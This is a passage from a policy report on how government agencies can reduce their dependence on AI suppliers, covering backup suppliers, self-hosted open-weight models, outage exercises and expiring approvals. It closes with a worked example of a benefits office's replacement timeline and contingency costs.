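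Suppliers will charge for such promises or offer a smaller discount, and the promises don't always hold. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two strongest models in June 2026, customers lost them that night, whatever their contracts said about notice. A bankrupt supplier may not keep its promises either. The agency also can't be sure that the returned data are usable until someone has loaded them into another system.

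A second supplier is better protection against a sudden loss, but the agency has to pay for another security approval and another round of tests, and it has to keep the second supplier ready. An office that receives 500 claims a week could send 50 of them to the second model every week, so that staff learn what kinds of mistakes it makes. It could also give both models the same 20 claims each week and review any that get different answers.

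This arrangement fails if the same event stops both suppliers, for example because they use the same cloud company or answer to the same government. It can also fail if a large supplier shuts down overnight, because thousands of organisations would turn to its rivals, which might not have enough computing power for all of them. An agency that wants guaranteed access has to pay for reserved capacity.

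### Models on the government's own computers

An agency can also run an open-weight model itself. It keeps its copy whatever the developer does, the model changes only when staff replace it, and confidential documents stay on the agency's network. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) compares this to owning instead of renting. The author has an interest in the argument because he works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models. But the argument is worth taking seriously because, he reports, three suppliers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI models through programming interfaces.

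Britain's Department for Business and Trade has tried running AI models itself, so that its staff could analyse trade agreements, consultation responses and parliamentary debates without sending confidential material to an outside AI service. Lambert (2025), a data scientist in the department, reports in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* that a first trial with 15 users had no critical problems and got good feedback. Lambert calls cost one of the biggest challenges, because powerful models need expensive chips. The department shares its chips between projects and is testing whether larger models run well enough on smaller machines.

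Chips cost about the same whether or not anyone is using them. If a department pays $300,000 a year for its machines and an outside service would charge 3 cents per document, its own machines are cheaper only above 10 million documents a year. A small agency won't process nearly that many, but several agencies could share machines.

The trade department runs its models on Amazon's cloud instead of its own chips, in a private area with no connection to the public internet. This protects the documents, but if Amazon closed the account, the department would have nowhere to run its models. It would still be better off than a customer of a closed model, because it could move its models to any suitable machine it found.

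The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American models. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. That lag hardly matters to an office that uses AI to read payslips, but it might matter a great deal to one that defends networks against hackers.

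In November 2026 the chairs of two US House committees called Chinese open-weight models a security risk (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They warned that ordinary tests may not reveal how such a model will behave. Companies can also copy a model, rename it and build it into other products, until customers no longer know where it came from. The chairs compared this with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

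Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to create an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. Such a list would help any government, since officials often don't know which model a supplier has used.

The chairs also argue that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind, especially in cybersecurity. They cite a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which an American developer reported in September was comparable at hacking to Mythos Preview, an American model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That still puts the Chinese model about five months behind. The example is a better argument for stronger defences than for a ban on official use of Zhipu's model,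 because a ban wouldn't stop criminals from using it.

The case for a ban on Chinese models is strong where a hidden flaw could do great damage, as in a model that writes code for a power grid. It is much weaker for a model that sorts consultation responses on an isolated machine, because the model cannot send them to Beijing. The agency would still depend on Chinese developers for improvements, though. Some of these developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. An agency could keep using the version it had, but it might not get later ones.

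Governments that don't want Chinese models can use open-weight models from the French company Mistral or the American companies Meta and OpenAI. But in the House Homeland Security Committee report, the chairs concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete at the price and performance customers want. An agency that avoids Chinese models may therefore have to pay more or accept a weaker model.

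### Staff and exercises

A government needs engineers to test the models, load the data and run the machines. A team of 15 at $250,000 each costs $3.75 million a year. That may be good value if easier switching stops the supplier from adding $8 million a year to its price, as the supplier could in the earlier example of lock-in. But the supplier might never have charged that much, and nobody sees the savings, so the team is an easy target when a government cuts staff. Its members can also get better-paid jobs with the suppliers. Vaintrob recommends higher salaries and faster hiring.

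An agency can test how well it would cope without an AI system by switching it off for a while. The US Naval Academy took a similar precaution in 2015, when it brought back lessons in steering by the stars, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite signals. In May 2021 a ransomware attack forced Ireland's health service to shut down its computers across the country. Hospitals went back to pen and paper, and the service needed about four months to restore all its servers. Although those computers weren't running AI, an office that lost an AI system without warning would face many of the same problems.

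Short exercises can understate the harm a long outage would do. Suppose the office with 500 new claims a week has ten officers who can each decide 20 a week by hand. After one day without the system, 60 claims are waiting. After six weeks, 1,800 are. The office should therefore measure how fast its staff work without the system and calculate the effect of a longer outage. It could limit the harm to claimants by switching the system off at only one branch. The office will learn little if managers choose a quiet week and everyone knows the date in advance.

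### Approvals that expire and work kept for people

Agencies tend to keep a system until something goes wrong. If its approval expires every two years, somebody has to decide whether to continue. Renewal could require the agency to show how many errors its reviewers had caught, what the last exercise found, and how long a replacement would now take. The review must also come early enough for the agency to replace the system before the contract ends. If a replacement takes 39 weeks and the review happens four weeks before the end, the agency will have to renew the contract regardless of what the review finds.

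Expiry dates often fail to end the programs they apply to. Section 702, an American surveillance law, lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies. Congress gave it an expiry date but renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, after officials warned that they could not do without it. Congress added some restrictions along the way, so the deadlines had some effect. But when a state depends on a system, its threat to let the approval lapse isn't very convincing.

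A government can also decide never to hand certain work over to AI. Vaintrob proposes clear "red lines" between appropriate and unsafe uses, with agreed responses if an agency crosses one. The rule would suit decisions for which no backup could start in time, and decisions that a person should be able to explain as their own, such as taking a child from its parents. The drawback is that people are slower than AI and sometimes make more mistakes. The rule can also stay in place but stop preventing dependence. British caseworkers still decide every asylum claim, but if they came to read only the AI summary, the Home Office could end up depending on the tool.

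### A benefits office without its AI system

The benefits office that would need nine months to replace its AI system, and whose claimants can manage for two weeks, could use several of these safeguards together. Suppose its 39 weeks consist of these steps, one after another:

| Step | Weeks now | Weeks after preparation | What the office prepares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a supplier and sign a contract | 12 | 1 | A standby contract with reserved capacity |
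| Move the data and rules | 9 | 2 | A monthly copy that staff have practised loading |
| Get security approval | 8 | 0 | Approval for the second system in advance |
| Test it on old claims | 6 | 2 | A stored set of claims with known correct answers |
| Train staff | 4 | 1 | Regular work with the second system |
| Total | 39 | 6 | |

If the supplier had to give six months' notice, the office could now replace it without interruption. If it lost the supplier suddenly, the office would still be four weeks short, so it also has to lengthen the time claimants can wait.

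For people who already receive benefits, the office can repeat last month's payment. Suppose that is acceptable for eight weeks. If 60,000 people receive benefits and 1% of them have a change of circumstances each week, up to 3,600 will be getting the wrong amount after six weeks, and the office will have to correct those payments later. The replacement time is now shorter than the tolerable outage, so the office no longer depends on the AI system to pay these people. But this works only if the office keeps the payment list outside the AI system, along with a simple program that can send the money.

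New claimants have no payment from last month. The ten officers can decide 200 of the 500 new claims a week, starting with the most urgent, which leaves 1,800 people waiting after six weeks. The office could keep 15 more officers on staff, which would cost $900,000 a year at $60,000 each. Or it could pay everyone in the queue an advance and write off the money paid to people who turn out not to qualify. If the advances average $600 and one person in ten doesn't qualify, this would cost $108,000, and only when the system fails. Advances are far cheaper, and writing off the losses avoids chasing poor people for debts. But some claimants will have rent that the advance doesn't cover, and the officers would have to find them quickly.

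If both suppliers were American and the US government restricted them together, the office would lose both systems. Replacing them would again take 39 weeks or more, and last month's payments would be badly out of date long before then. Even a year-old open-weight model on the office's own machines could shorten the wait. The model would only have to read payslips and list the amounts, because ordinary software could apply the law.
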